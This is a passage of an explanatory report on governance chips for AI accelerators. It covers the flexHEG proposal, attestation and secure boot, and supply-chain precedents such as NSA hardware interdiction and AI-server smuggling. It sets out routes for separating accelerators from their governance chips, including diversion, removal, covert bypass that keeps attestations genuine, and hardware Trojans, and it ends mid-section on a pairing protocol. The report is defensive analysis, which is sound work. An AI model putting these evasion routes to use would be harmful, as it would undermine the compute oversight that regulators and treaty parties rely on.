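# Supply-chain interception of AI accelerators with governance chips, and the defences against it

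## Governance chips and why an accelerator might lose one

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use, which are data-centre GPUs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei have competing designs, such as Google's TPU. Leading AI developers need thousands of accelerators at a time, and few companies can make them, so researchers who want to verify claims about AI development have turned to the hardware. Several proposals would put a small trusted processor, called a governance chip, next to or inside each accelerator. The governance chip would track what the accelerator computes and, in some versions, stop computations that break a rule.

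These proposals work only while the accelerator and the governance chip stay together. An accelerator passes through factories, warehouses and freight companies before it reaches a data centre. Interception means gaining access to hardware during manufacture, storage or shipping in order to divert or alter it. An interceptor might obtain accelerators that never received a governance chip, that have lost theirs, or that carry a false one. Separation is the common name for these outcomes, in which the accelerator works without a genuine governance chip to check or limit it.

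### From die to data centre

A chip factory prints many copies of a design on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into individual pieces, called dies. A die needs a package, a housing that protects it and connects it to the outside. One package can join several dies, and small dies that share a package are called chiplets. Packages go onto a circuit board, boards go into a server tray, and trays slide into a rack.

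*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses Nvidia's NVL72 rack as its example of current equipment. The rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs in 18 trays, and nine switches connect the GPUs to one another. Each tray has two boards, and each board carries two GPUs, a general-purpose processor and two network cards.

A governance chip could sit at almost any of these levels. It could be a region of the accelerator's own die, a chiplet in the same package, a component on the board, or a card that plugs into the tray. The further it is from the die, the easier it is to add to existing accelerators, but also the easier it is to leave off.

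### The flexHEG design

One detailed proposal is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and the British research funding agency ARIA commissioned a series of reports on it. The overview report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes placing each accelerator and its memory in a secure enclosure with a governance chip, called the guarantee processor. Several accelerators could also share one enclosure and governance chip. The design would be open source so that states that distrust each other could each examine it for backdoors.

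Petrie and Aarne list several kinds of data that the governance chip might use. The accelerator's memory holds the current state of the model. The instructions sent to the accelerator indicate roughly what kind of work it is doing, and counters on the accelerator tally its operations. Power consumption is a cruder signal but is hard to falsify without physically changing the machine. Network traffic matters because a large training run spreads over thousands of accelerators, each of which may appear on its own to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The governance chip can be small compared with the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have roughly 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, enough to spot-check the GPU by repeating the work of one of its 192 processing units.

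To block a computation rather than only observe it, the governance chip must control something the accelerator cannot work without. It could be an interlock, a component that the accelerator's data must pass through, or it could hold the encryption keys for traffic between accelerators, which would let it limit how many can work on one task. It could also halt the accelerator when a time-limited permission runs out or when its own firmware (built-in software) is out of date. Petrie and colleagues mention three months as a possible interval for compulsory updates. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements for such a device, Davidad asks for new rules to arrive much more often, perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could use the mechanism in an emergency.

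The enclosure is needed because the accelerator's owner has physical possession of it and, with enough time and the right tools, could modify the hardware to bypass the governance chip or measure it to extract secrets. A tamper-evident enclosure records interference, while a tamper-responsive one reacts by erasing keys or permanently disabling the accelerator. Davidad says a device under physical attack should "fail bricked", leaving the attacker with neither a working processor nor readable data. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the governance chip so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

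All of these protections begin when someone closes the enclosure. They do nothing for an accelerator that never went into one.

### Keys, signatures and attestation

A regulator or foreign inspector cannot watch a governance chip at work, so they rely on messages from it and use digital signatures to tell genuine messages from forgeries. The chip holds a key pair, which is two mathematically linked values. It signs each message with the private key, which stays inside the chip. Anyone may have the public key and use it to check the signature.

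A toy version of RSA, a long-established signature scheme, shows the principle. The public key is (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the chip computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. The inspector computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the message. If someone had changed the message to "5" on the way, the numbers would not match, and producing a new signature would require the private key. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key, because 33 is easily factored into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody can factor in practice with today's computers. Large quantum computers could factor them, so Petrie and Aarne would prefer a governance chip with quantum-secure signatures.

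The inspector still has to know whose public key this is. A chip receives or generates its keys in a factory step called provisioning. During this step, the manufacturer signs a certificate, which is a short statement that the public key (33, 3) belongs to governance chip A. An inspector who has the manufacturer's public key can check the certificate without trusting whoever delivered it.

The inspector sends chip A a nonce, a number used only once, such as 48213. The chip replies with a signed message that contains 48213, its identity, its firmware version and the claim being checked, such as that the accelerator has stayed below an agreed amount of computation. A device's signed statement about its identity and the software it runs is called an attestation. In flexHEG, it would also include claims about the accelerator's work. The nonce stops the owner from replaying last month's reply,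 which would contain last month's number. An impostor with a new key pair would also fail because it would have no certificate.

The firmware version in the reply is unreliable if the chip can run altered firmware that reports whatever the owner likes. Secure boot largely prevents this. Each time the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. Rollback protection adds a minimum version number, so the chip also rejects old releases that are properly signed but have known flaws. Petrie and Aarne point out that secure boot does not fully withstand physical attack. On chips without suitable protection, physical interference can make the check pass when it should fail. Designers commonly respond by having the chip perform important checks several times.

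A correct reply establishes that a device with chip A's private key took part in the exchange, but not that the device is next to a particular accelerator, or any accelerator at all. The reply alone therefore cannot rule out that the chip has been separated from its accelerator. Ruling that out requires pairing, which binds one governance chip to one accelerator so that each can recognise the other.

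### Verifying past use and enforcing future rules

The flexHEG reports describe two purposes for governance chips. In verification, the owner of the accelerators proves something about how they have run, such as that training a model took fewer than a stated number of operations, without revealing the model. In enforcement, the governance chip holds a set of rules and blocks computations that break them. Petrie and colleagues consider both as a basis for international agreements. Verification would let the other parties find out about a violation but would not prevent it. Under enforcement, several states would have to approve any change in the rules, so even a powerful state could not simply drop them. A powerful state with its own chip factories could still leave the agreement gradually by making accelerators without governance chips.

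Suppose an agreement is verified by requiring every declared accelerator to produce an attestation each week. An accelerator that has lost its governance chip cannot produce one, and inspectors can ask why it is missing. Petrie and Aarne propose something similar for tampering, in which each accelerator would send a frequent "all OK" signal and someone would investigate those that stopped. Some would stop for innocent reasons, because hardware often fails. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. An owner who says that a unit broke down will often be telling the truth, so a missing attestation is a reason to investigate but does not prove wrongdoing.

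Inspectors notice a missing attestation only if they expect one, so an accelerator that disappears from the factory before anyone has recorded it leaves no gap in their files. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues add other measures to flexHEG in their sketch of an international regime, including monitoring of the relevant chip factories and a register of powerful AI chips. A fake governance chip with a valid key would be worse than a missing one, because inspectors would receive the attestation they expect, but it would be false.

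Separation damages enforcement in a different way. The governance chip imposed the restrictions, so without it the accelerator runs whatever its owner loads. If the agreement relies on the rules enforcing themselves, there may be nobody expecting reports from that accelerator, and the separation may go unnoticed. Petrie and colleagues count it as an advantage of enforcement that even rogue actors could not break the rules, which would reduce the need to control who has access to the accelerators. A regime that relied on this advantage would look less closely at buyers, and an unrestricted accelerator would be harder to find among thousands of restricted ones.

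Late discovery may also be of little use. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo that called for work on the design, argues that penalties after the fact may not suffice where a violation could contribute to a catastrophe. It therefore requires that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check and keep the device usable, even through sophisticated physical tampering. The 2025 reports are less strict about verification, for which Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient if nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. They reserve permanent disablement for enforcement.

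### Covert and overt adversaries

The protection needed depends on whether the adversary is covert, meaning they tamper only if nobody will notice, or overt, meaning they do not mind being noticed.

Petrie and Aarne treat companies under domestic regulation as covert adversaries. A company has to fear whistleblowers, so it can involve only a few trusted employees. Random inspections would limit it to changes that are hard to detect, or to tampering with a small number of devices that it could plausibly report as lost. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent, in which dozens of employees took part in modifications that let cars pass tests they should have failed. A state that secretly breaks a treaty is also a covert adversary, but it might assign hundreds of specialists to the task. It might also have helped design or manufacture the governance chip, and could have introduced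 a weakness then.

A state that openly abandons a treaty is an overt adversary. It could put thousands of experts to work on the accelerators it already has, and it would not care about leaving broken seals. Verification is meant to reveal a breach, and this breach is already public, so only enforcement addresses this case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, on the model of international nuclear inspections, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. That seems right for covert adversaries. But evidence of tampering comes too late to deter an overt one, so the defence must either make the accelerator useless or make the attack cost too much to repeat.

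The number of devices matters as much as the attacker's attitude. Someone who wants to steal a model's weights (its learned numbers) may need to compromise only one device that holds them. Someone who wants to escape limits on training needs many accelerators, and Petrie and Aarne mention thousands or millions. The training runs they cite indicate the lower end. Meta used 16,000 H100s for Llama 3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of the less capable H800s over 56 days for its V3 model. To repeat even the DeepSeek run with unrestricted hardware, a covert adversary would need about two thousand accelerators to go missing without anyone investigating.

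Petrie and Aarne therefore aim to make circumvention cost more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances, rather than to achieve perfect security. The cost of a physical attack depends on the equipment, time and failure rate for each device. They think state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate. Interception early in the supply chain could avoid this cost, because accelerators that never received an enclosure or a governance chip have no defences to overcome one unit at a time. If they work without a governance chip, the interceptor's costs are those of diverting the shipment and hiding the loss, which need not rise in proportion to the number of accelerators.

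### What exists so far

Related mechanisms are already in use. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2024 that Google remotely verifies that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised, and that many video games use a small security processor, the trusted platform module, to prevent cheating. Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing, which protects data during processing and includes attestation. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim this protection would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), such features perform several of the functions that a governance chip would, but full on-chip governance is not yet available for most hardware.

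The complete flexHEG device is much less advanced. According to the 2024 memo, a consolidated effort could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The memo rated the components between 2 and 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, with a target of 7 or above for all of them by the end of the effort. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still called flexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules". In April 2026 Ansari discussed flexHEG as one form of on-chip compute metering and rated that whole category as requiring research and development. This rating corresponds to levels 2 and 3, for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, which would then take another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

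At least one partial prototype exists. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG device that measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution from outside. This covers one of the data sources on their list, but the device is not an enclosed processor that can block computations. Ansari's rating relies on published literature, and the remark about missing prototypes comes from an earlier paper that Ansari cites, so Ansari could have missed recent or unpublished work. On this evidence, the full governance chip was still a proposal in spring 2026, with no public prototype of the whole design and no commercial product.

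### The assembly chain

The first component in the memo's design is a secure processor inside "a securely assembled chassis". A footnote to that passage excludes methods of securing the assembly chain from the proposal's scope, such as detecting and inspecting chip factories and tracing components in transit between manufacturing facilities. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* does suggest supplying power to devices during shipping so that their tamper sensors keep working. That would protect a finished device, but a bare accelerator on its way to the plant that will add the governance chip has no such sensors.

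The 2025 reports acknowledge the problem but do not work out a solution. Petrie and colleagues write that all relevant parties would need to be satisfied with the security and monitoring of the supply chain for enclosures and governance chips. Petrie and Aarne note that someone could divert some components before a governance chip is added, and that this is harder if the governance chip is part of the accelerator's die. They suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million for four development projects, none of which focuses on the assembly chain: an enclosure, a governance chip, a method for logging computations and software for checking the logs.

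The omission is more serious because the plan is also designed for speed. Building the governance chip into the die would take years and the full cooperation of the accelerator's designer, so Petrie and Aarne look for parts that a third party could add or replace sooner. Their leading candidate is the network card. They note that such retrofits may need additional supply-chain security, because the new part arrives after the accelerator is manufactured. Until it arrives, the accelerator is a finished product without a governance chip.

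## Where interception can happen between the wafer and the data centre

An accelerator becomes usable in steps, and the governance chip is added at one of them. The accelerator is easiest to misuse if it can already work, or nearly work, before the governance chip is added. How long it spends in that state depends on whether the governance chip is on the same die as the accelerator, in the same package, or retrofitted, meaning added to the board or plugged into the server after the accelerator is complete.

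### From wafer to repair

*Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (Areno, 2020), a white paper for Intel, divides the life of a component into seven stages, from concept to deployment. The chip, the component that carries it and the finished system each go through this cycle. Several companies therefore test and deliver the same accelerator in turn, and Areno warns that an insider with access could insert or swap parts at any stage.

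The table follows one accelerator from the wafer onwards. It shows what kind of organisation usually holds the accelerator at each stage, although arrangements differ between suppliers and one company may cover several stages. None of the governance chip layouts is in commercial use yet, so the third column describes where each would place the chip.

| Stage | Usual holder | Is the governance chip attached? | What an interceptor would gain |
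|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Chip factory | Same die: yes. Same package and retrofitted: no | Surplus or altered dies, which still need memory and a package |
| Wafer test | Chip factory or test company | Same die: yes. Same package and retrofitted: no | Working dies that the records list as faulty |
| Packaging with memory | Chip factory or packaging company | Same die: yes. Same package: from this stage on. Retrofitted: no | Accelerators without the governance chiplet |
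| Final test and provisioning | Test company or accelerator designer | Same die and same package: yes, but without keys until provisioning. Retrofitted: no | Accelerators that lack keys or final security settings, or that the records list as scrap |
| Board assembly | Electronics manufacturer | Same die and same package: yes. Retrofitted: possibly from this stage on | Tested accelerators that need only a board and a server |
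| Server integration | Server manufacturer | Same die and same package: yes. Retrofitted: possibly from this stage on, as a card | Working boards without the governance card |
| Shipping | Freight company | Yes, unless the buyer will fit a retrofitted component | Complete servers, and time alone with them |
| Storage | Distributor, warehouse company or buyer | Yes, unless the buyer will fit a retrofitted component | Complete servers, and perhaps months before anyone looks for them |
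| Installation | Data-centre operator and its contractors | Yes, but this is the last chance to fit a retrofitted component | Servers that enter service without the component, or with wiring that avoids it |
| Repair | Operator, server manufacturer or repair company | Yes, unless the repairer takes it off | Accelerators that the records list as broken, or that return to service with a false governance chip |

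A bare die is of little use to most thieves. It must be packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that all leading accelerators use, and Petrie and Aarne note that HBM is difficult to manufacture. A thief would need a supply of HBM and a plant that could package it with the dies. A state with its own chip industry might have both, but an ordinary smuggler would not. Once the accelerator has passed its final test, it still needs a board, a power supply, cooling and a server, but far more companies can provide these.

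Some of the accelerators at risk would never appear in an inventory. Areno describes overproduction, in which a factory makes more copies of a chip than it reports to the designer, who then cannot track the extra ones. A dishonest tester could also record a good die as faulty and take it, since every production line yields some faulty dies. Areno discusses false test results as a way to hide malicious changes to a chip, but they would hide theft equally well.

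The same thing can happen at the end of an accelerator's life. In what Areno calls fictitious recycling, someone intercepts parts on their way to a recycler and puts them back on the market. Meta's accelerators failed often during the Llama 3 training run, so an owner could plausibly write one off when it needs repair. Once it is officially scrap, it can leave the building without anyone having to steal it from a shipment.

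Areno points out that an attacker can alter a product in transit, after the most extensive tests are over. A governance chip that passed every test before leaving the server manufacturer may therefore no longer be there when the server reaches the data centre.

### Four routes to separation

If the governance chip sits on a network card that the server manufacturer plugs into each tray, an interceptor could separate the accelerators from the chip by diverting them before the card is installed, removing or bypassing the card, or altering the hardware design.

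Diversion means taking accelerators before they are paired with the governance chip, so the interceptor has no protection to defeat. In this example, the accelerators might go to another server manufacturer, which fits ordinary network cards.

In a removal, the interceptor takes off a governance chip that is already in place or replaces it with a false one, here by changing the card. If the original chip was already in service, the attestations stop unless a false chip can produce convincing ones.

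The replacement may also start in the governance chip's own supply chain. Petrie and Aarne expect that in some cases separate parties will need to make the governance chip and its enclosure, which means more factories and deliveries to protect. Areno describes how an attacker who cannot reach a manufacturer's own parts might attack its suppliers instead, so that a board assembler receives a mixture of genuine and malicious components. A malicious copy may draw more or less power than the genuine part, but someone has to switch it on to detect the difference. Areno considers such copies easy to insert where staff check components by eye.

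In a bypass, the genuine governance chip stays attached and keeps working, but the data it should monitor takes another path. For instance, an adversary might add a second network connection to the server in the example. The governance chip would then measure very little traffic and sign an attestation accurately reporting that measurement. This would suit a covert adversary, because inspectors would receive every message they expected, signed with a genuine key. An overt adversary has less reason to do this and could simply remove the card.

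In design alteration, an attacker changes the circuit before or during fabrication so that the governance function is missing or a hidden signal can switch it off. This is one use of a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuit. The attacker needs access to the design or the factory, but every die made from the altered design has the same flaw, so a thousand unrestricted accelerators cost the attacker little more than one.

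### Which routes each layout leaves open

The next table applies the four routes to the three layouts. It assumes that the accelerator works normally without its governance chip. If the accelerator did not, diversion and removal would yield far less.

| Route | Same die | Same package | Retrofitted board component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Mostly closed, apart from dies taken before provisioning | Open until packaging, but the interceptor must package the dies | Open until someone fits the component |
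| Removal | Requires work on the silicon itself | Requires opening the package without ruining it | Open to anyone who can reach the board, unless an enclosure prevents it |
| Bypass | Difficult, because the signals stay inside the chip | Requires access to connections inside the package | Easiest where the component is off the main data path |
| Design alteration | Open, and one altered design is enough | Open, in either die | Open, but rarely worth the effort |

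Petrie and Aarne expect the same-die layout to make diversion harder because the accelerator and governance chip share masks, the plates that hold the pattern for each layer of a die. Every die made with these masks includes the governance chip, so no one can take an accelerator before the chip is added.

Even then, a gap remains, because a die taken before provisioning contains the governance circuit but not its keys or final settings. Many chips use one-time fuses to control access to particular functions, and Areno warns that an attacker who interferes with the fuses could keep factory-only functions available. The designer would have to ensure that an accelerator with blank fuses does no useful work. Otherwise an interceptor could take accelerators between fabrication and provisioning and use them despite the governance circuit.

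A quicker version of the same-die layout would leave more opportunity for interception. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small control processors on each of its GPUs, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that a firmware update could give processors of this kind the governance function. Anyone who obtained the accelerator before that update would have a finished product with ordinary firmware, much as in the retrofitted layout.

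The governance circuit is hardest to remove or bypass when it shares a die with the accelerator, because the signals an attacker would want to change never leave the chip. Petrie and Aarne think tampering with the circuit would probably take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. An attacker would also have to repeat the work on each accelerator, so an adversary who wants thousands of them would have a reason to target the design instead, since a single change there affects every chip made from it.

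The same-die layout is weakest against that kind of change, because one factory makes both the accelerator and its governance chip. With separate chips, the governance chip can come from a factory that the accelerator's manufacturer does not control. Petrie and Aarne consider buying several governance chips from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and following the majority if they disagree. That could protect against one altered governance chip, but not against an accelerator that ignores all of them.

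In the same-package layout, the packaging company could leave the governance chiplet out of some packages and report them as failures. An outsider would have to steal bare dies and work out how to package them, so diversion is possible mainly for a state or a company already in the business. Petrie and Aarne also discuss putting the governance function in the HBM, where it would have direct access to the data the accelerator is processing. Because the accelerator needs HBM, an interceptor could not simply leave out this governance chip and would have to find compatible memory without one.

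Retrofitted components give an interceptor the most opportunities. Petrie and Aarne say that retrofitted hardware may be easier for an attacker to decouple from the accelerator than integrated hardware, and suggest an enclosure, which could also be retrofitted, as a possible defence. They favour putting the governance chip on the network card, partly because a data-centre owner can replace Nvidia's card with another manufacturer's, as Amazon does in its NVL72 systems. But a slot that accepts Amazon's card will also accept an ordinary card in place of one with a governance chip, unless the accelerator or the server checks which card is installed.

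How easily an attacker could bypass a governance chip depends heavily on which component contains it. Petrie and Aarne consider a plug-in server management module, which would be simple to replace with a version containing a governance chip. But the module is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. A governance chip in a spare expansion slot might read the accelerator's memory directly, but its requests would pass through several other components, and they warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify the responses.

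A network card is better placed because traffic to other servers has to pass through it, but it still misses traffic between directly linked accelerators. Petrie and Aarne give the capacity of those links on an H100 as 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 128 for the connection to the wider network. In an NVL72 rack, the GPUs can exchange data through the rack's own switches without using the network cards. A governance chip on the card would therefore need another source of data, such as the accelerators' memory, to monitor a single rack's activity. It would be more useful against a training run spread over many racks, provided the racks had no other connection to each other.

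An enclosure could make removal and bypass harder in every layout, but its size affects when protection begins. Petrie and Aarne note that a chip-sized enclosure can go on early in the supply chain. An enclosure around a tray or rack is easier to design, but it can only go on once the tray or rack is complete.

### Interdiction of network equipment

No governance chips are in commercial use, so there are no known cases of separation to study. In the closest precedents, people altered other computer equipment or diverted complete AI servers.

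The best-documented alterations are the work of the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, became public in May 2014 after Edward Snowden leaked it. It describes how agency staff intercepted servers, routers and other network devices on their way to surveillance targets and redirected them to a secret location. There they installed implants that would later contact the agency, repackaged the devices and sent them on to the buyers. The journalist Glenn Greenwald, quoted in Network Computing's *NSA Allegedly Installs Backdoors On US Network Devices* (2014), wrote that the agency repackaged devices with a factory seal.

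The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* (2019) identifies one of the targets as Syria's state telecommunications company, which had ordered equipment for its part of the internet backbone. Several months after delivery, one of the implants connected back to the agency, which found that it could also reach the country's mobile network. In another operation, the agency intercepted an order from a manufacturer in China for a network that carried classified calls. The Intercept also reports that French intelligence supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could read everything on them by 2004. German intelligence, it reports, had set up front companies to gain access to supply chains; an interceptor that owns the supplier does not need to seize goods in transit.

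These operations show that a capable state can open equipment, change it and deliver it without the buyer noticing for months. Removing or replacing a governance chip would require similar access, but the buyer would often have different interests. The Syrian company wanted equipment that nobody had tampered with and would presumably have complained about a broken seal. A buyer who wants unrestricted accelerators may have arranged the tampering, so someone else would have to check the delivery.

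A few well-chosen routers can expose a whole telephone network, but a large training run needs thousands of accelerators, and tampering with that many would be harder to hide. A 2009 US National Intelligence Estimate described supply-chain attacks as "difficult and resource-intensive", according to The Intercept. The estimate also acknowledged that the agencies lacked the means to detect such attacks reliably. The published cases therefore show what is possible but are a poor guide to how often it happens.

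### The disputed Supermicro implants

Evidence of tampering in the factory is much weaker. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards made in China and sold by the American company Supermicro. The alleged victims included Apple, Amazon and almost 30 other companies. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story, and Supermicro said that neither it nor an outside auditor had found any malicious chips. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies, as CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reported.

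Bloomberg stood by its report, citing 17 anonymous sources and more than 100 interviews. Three weeks after publication, nobody had been able to corroborate it, according to *Bloomberg story to fuel suspicion of China's hardware* (2018). There is still no public proof that the implants existed, so the story cannot count as a precedent for tampering with governance chips.

The story did lead several specialists to assess the method. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher who dismissed the story, told The Intercept that the attack it described would have worked. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation also found an attack during design or manufacture plausible, but called it highly risky for the attacker and said less risky alternatives would suit the task better.

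Galperin was talking about espionage, where intercepting one shipment may be enough. The choice is less clear for separation. Altering the design would spread the cost over every accelerator, but the altered accelerators would also reach customers and inspectors who might examine them. A factory that secretly made extra accelerators without the governance function could avoid this problem by never selling them openly.

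### Smuggling complete servers

Ordinary smuggling moves a complete product to someone who is not allowed to have it. A smuggled accelerator arrives with its governance chip, and any rules the chip enforces still apply. Separation can happen without smuggling, for example if a data-centre operator takes lawful delivery of accelerators and never fits the governance cards. But smuggling can make separation easier by giving the new owner as much time as they need to attack the hardware.

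In March 2026, in the largest recent US prosecution for AI server smuggling, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China: a co-founder of a US server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations without naming the manufacturer. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that it is widely believed to be Supermicro, which was not charged.

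Prosecutors say the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer often assembled them in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to the company in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Not all of those necessarily went to China, but the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that at least $510 million worth did between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

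The defendants allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers to satisfy auditors. The manufacturer's compliance team audited one warehouse in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, security cameras recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, which they moved to the replicas and their boxes.

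The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and the manager is still a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The allegations against those two remain unproven.

Nothing in the published allegations suggests that anyone altered the accelerators, which were valuable to the buyers as they were. The same is true of a separate case, in which federal prosecutors accuse a man of hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that an undercover agent watched workers changing labels at a New Jersey warehouse. In both cases, the alleged deception concerned paperwork, packaging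 and labels.

The methods would still be useful for separation. If each dummy stood in for a missing server, thousands of servers were missing from those sites, and each would have contained at least one accelerator. DeepSeek used about two thousand accelerators to train V3. A scheme of this size could therefore supply a serious training run if the accelerators had no governance chips, or if the new owner could remove the chips.

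Governance chips could make the dummies easier to expose, because an empty case cannot sign a reply to an inspector's nonce. If the chips were on retrofitted cards, however, the interceptor could move the genuine cards into the dummy servers and ship the accelerators without them. The cards would still sign correct replies from the warehouse. To detect the substitution, an inspector would need evidence that each card was still connected to the accelerator it was supposed to govern.

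## Cryptographic pairing of the governance chip and the accelerator

A genuine governance card can sign correct replies from a warehouse of dummy servers because its replies don't depend on a particular accelerator. Pairing would create that dependence. The governance chip and the accelerator would each hold a private key and a permanent record of the other's public key, and each would reject any other partner.

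*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple form of pairing, called component pairing, in which components compare identifiers and stop working in any new combination. The proposal is aimed at attackers who take equipment apart and reassemble it without breaking into a chip, such as the assembly lines reported in November 2023 to be converting consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. An identifier alone would be weak protection because anyone who can read it can copy it, whereas a private key that stays inside the chip is much harder to copy.

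### Preparing the two chips

The example protocol here combines standard cryptographic parts and is not an existing product. It pairs an accelerator, A17, with a governance chip, G52.

The governance chip and the accelerator each generate a key pair from electrical noise in their own circuits. Each chip's manufacturer reads out the public key and signs a certificate for it. At a pairing station in the factory, a machine checks both certificates and has each chip sign a random number to confirm that it holds the matching private key. The machine then computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each public key. This is a short value that changes unpredictably if the key changes, and nobody can feasibly find a second key with the same fingerprint. Finally, the machine writes each chip's fingerprint to the other's one-time fuses, a kind of memory that a chip can write once but never reset.

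The keys should come from the chips themselves. In *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains, Flashbots rejects the common practice of key injection, in which someone generates the key elsewhere, writes it into the chip and can keep a copy. Flashbots estimates that up to ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and other steps before delivery. It suggests generating the key only when someone verifies the chip or the operator receives it, so that nobody earlier in the chain could have extracted it.

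The advice to deliver chips without keys suits a customer who distrusts the supply chain, but is less suitable for a regulator who distrusts the operator. A governance chip that reaches the operator without a key also has no certificate to distinguish it from a fake. For pairing, it seems better to generate and certify the keys in the factory, although someone must protect them from then on.

The private key must also be stored securely inside the chip. Flashbots notes that a key stored in fuses is hard to defend against an attacker with physical access, because blown fuses are fairly large features. The chip could instead derive a secret from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose tiny manufacturing variations yield a value unique to that chip. Flashbots favours using both a PUF and a randomly generated key, so that an attacker would have to obtain two secrets. Ansari cites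 a researcher who considers PUFs a possible way to identify chips but wants more research on their security and feasibility.

### The messages at start-up

Each time the accelerator starts, the two chips exchange the messages in this table. A firmware measurement is a fingerprint of the firmware a chip has loaded.

| Message | Contents | What the recipient checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator to governance chip | The identity A17, the nonce 48213 and a temporary public value | Whether its fuses list A17 as a partner |
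| 2. Governance chip to accelerator | G52's public key, and a signature over both identities, the nonce 48213, a new nonce 90657, G52's firmware measurement and both chips' temporary values | The key's fingerprint against the fuses, the signature, its own identity and nonce, and the measurement against an approved list |
| 3. Accelerator to governance chip | A17's public key, and a signature over both identities, both nonces, A17's firmware measurement and both temporary values | The same points, with 90657 as the nonce |
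| 4. Repeated in both directions while the accelerator runs | A counter and a short code computed with the session key | Whether the code is correct and the counter has advanced |

The fuse check rejects every governance chip except G52, even genuine ones from the same factory. The signature shows that the sender has G52's private key and not just a copy of its public key, which anyone could have made.

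The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying a recording of an earlier start, as long as no nonce is repeated. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) similarly uses nonces to stop an accelerator's owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie calculates that a random 128-bit nonce has about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching any of 36 trillion earlier ones. An attacker might still tamper with the random number generator. Petrie suggests instead building each nonce from a unique identifier and a counter stored in fuses. One licence a day for five years would use about 2,000 fuse bits.

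The identities matter when one governance chip serves several accelerators, which Petrie and colleagues allow for in flexHEG. Suppose governance chip G52 serves accelerators A17 and A18, and an interceptor passes A17's nonce to G52 as if it came from A18. G52 would sign a reply naming A18, so A17 would reject it.

The firmware measurement rules out a genuine G52 that runs altered firmware, provided that the code that takes the measurement is itself sound.

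The temporary values let the two chips agree on a session key without ever sending it. In an example with small numbers, both chips use the public numbers 5 and 23. The accelerator picks a secret number, 7, computes 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The governance chip picks 3, computes 5³ = 125 and sends the remainder, 10. The accelerator then computes 10⁷ and the governance chip computes 17³. When each divides its result by 23, both get a remainder of 14, which neither has sent. An eavesdropper sees only 5, 23, 17 and 10. With numbers hundreds of digits long, today's computers could not find the shared value from what the eavesdropper sees.

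Both chips sign the temporary values they exchange. Otherwise, an interceptor could substitute its own values, agree on a separate key with each chip, and alter the messages passing between them.

### Which chip checks which

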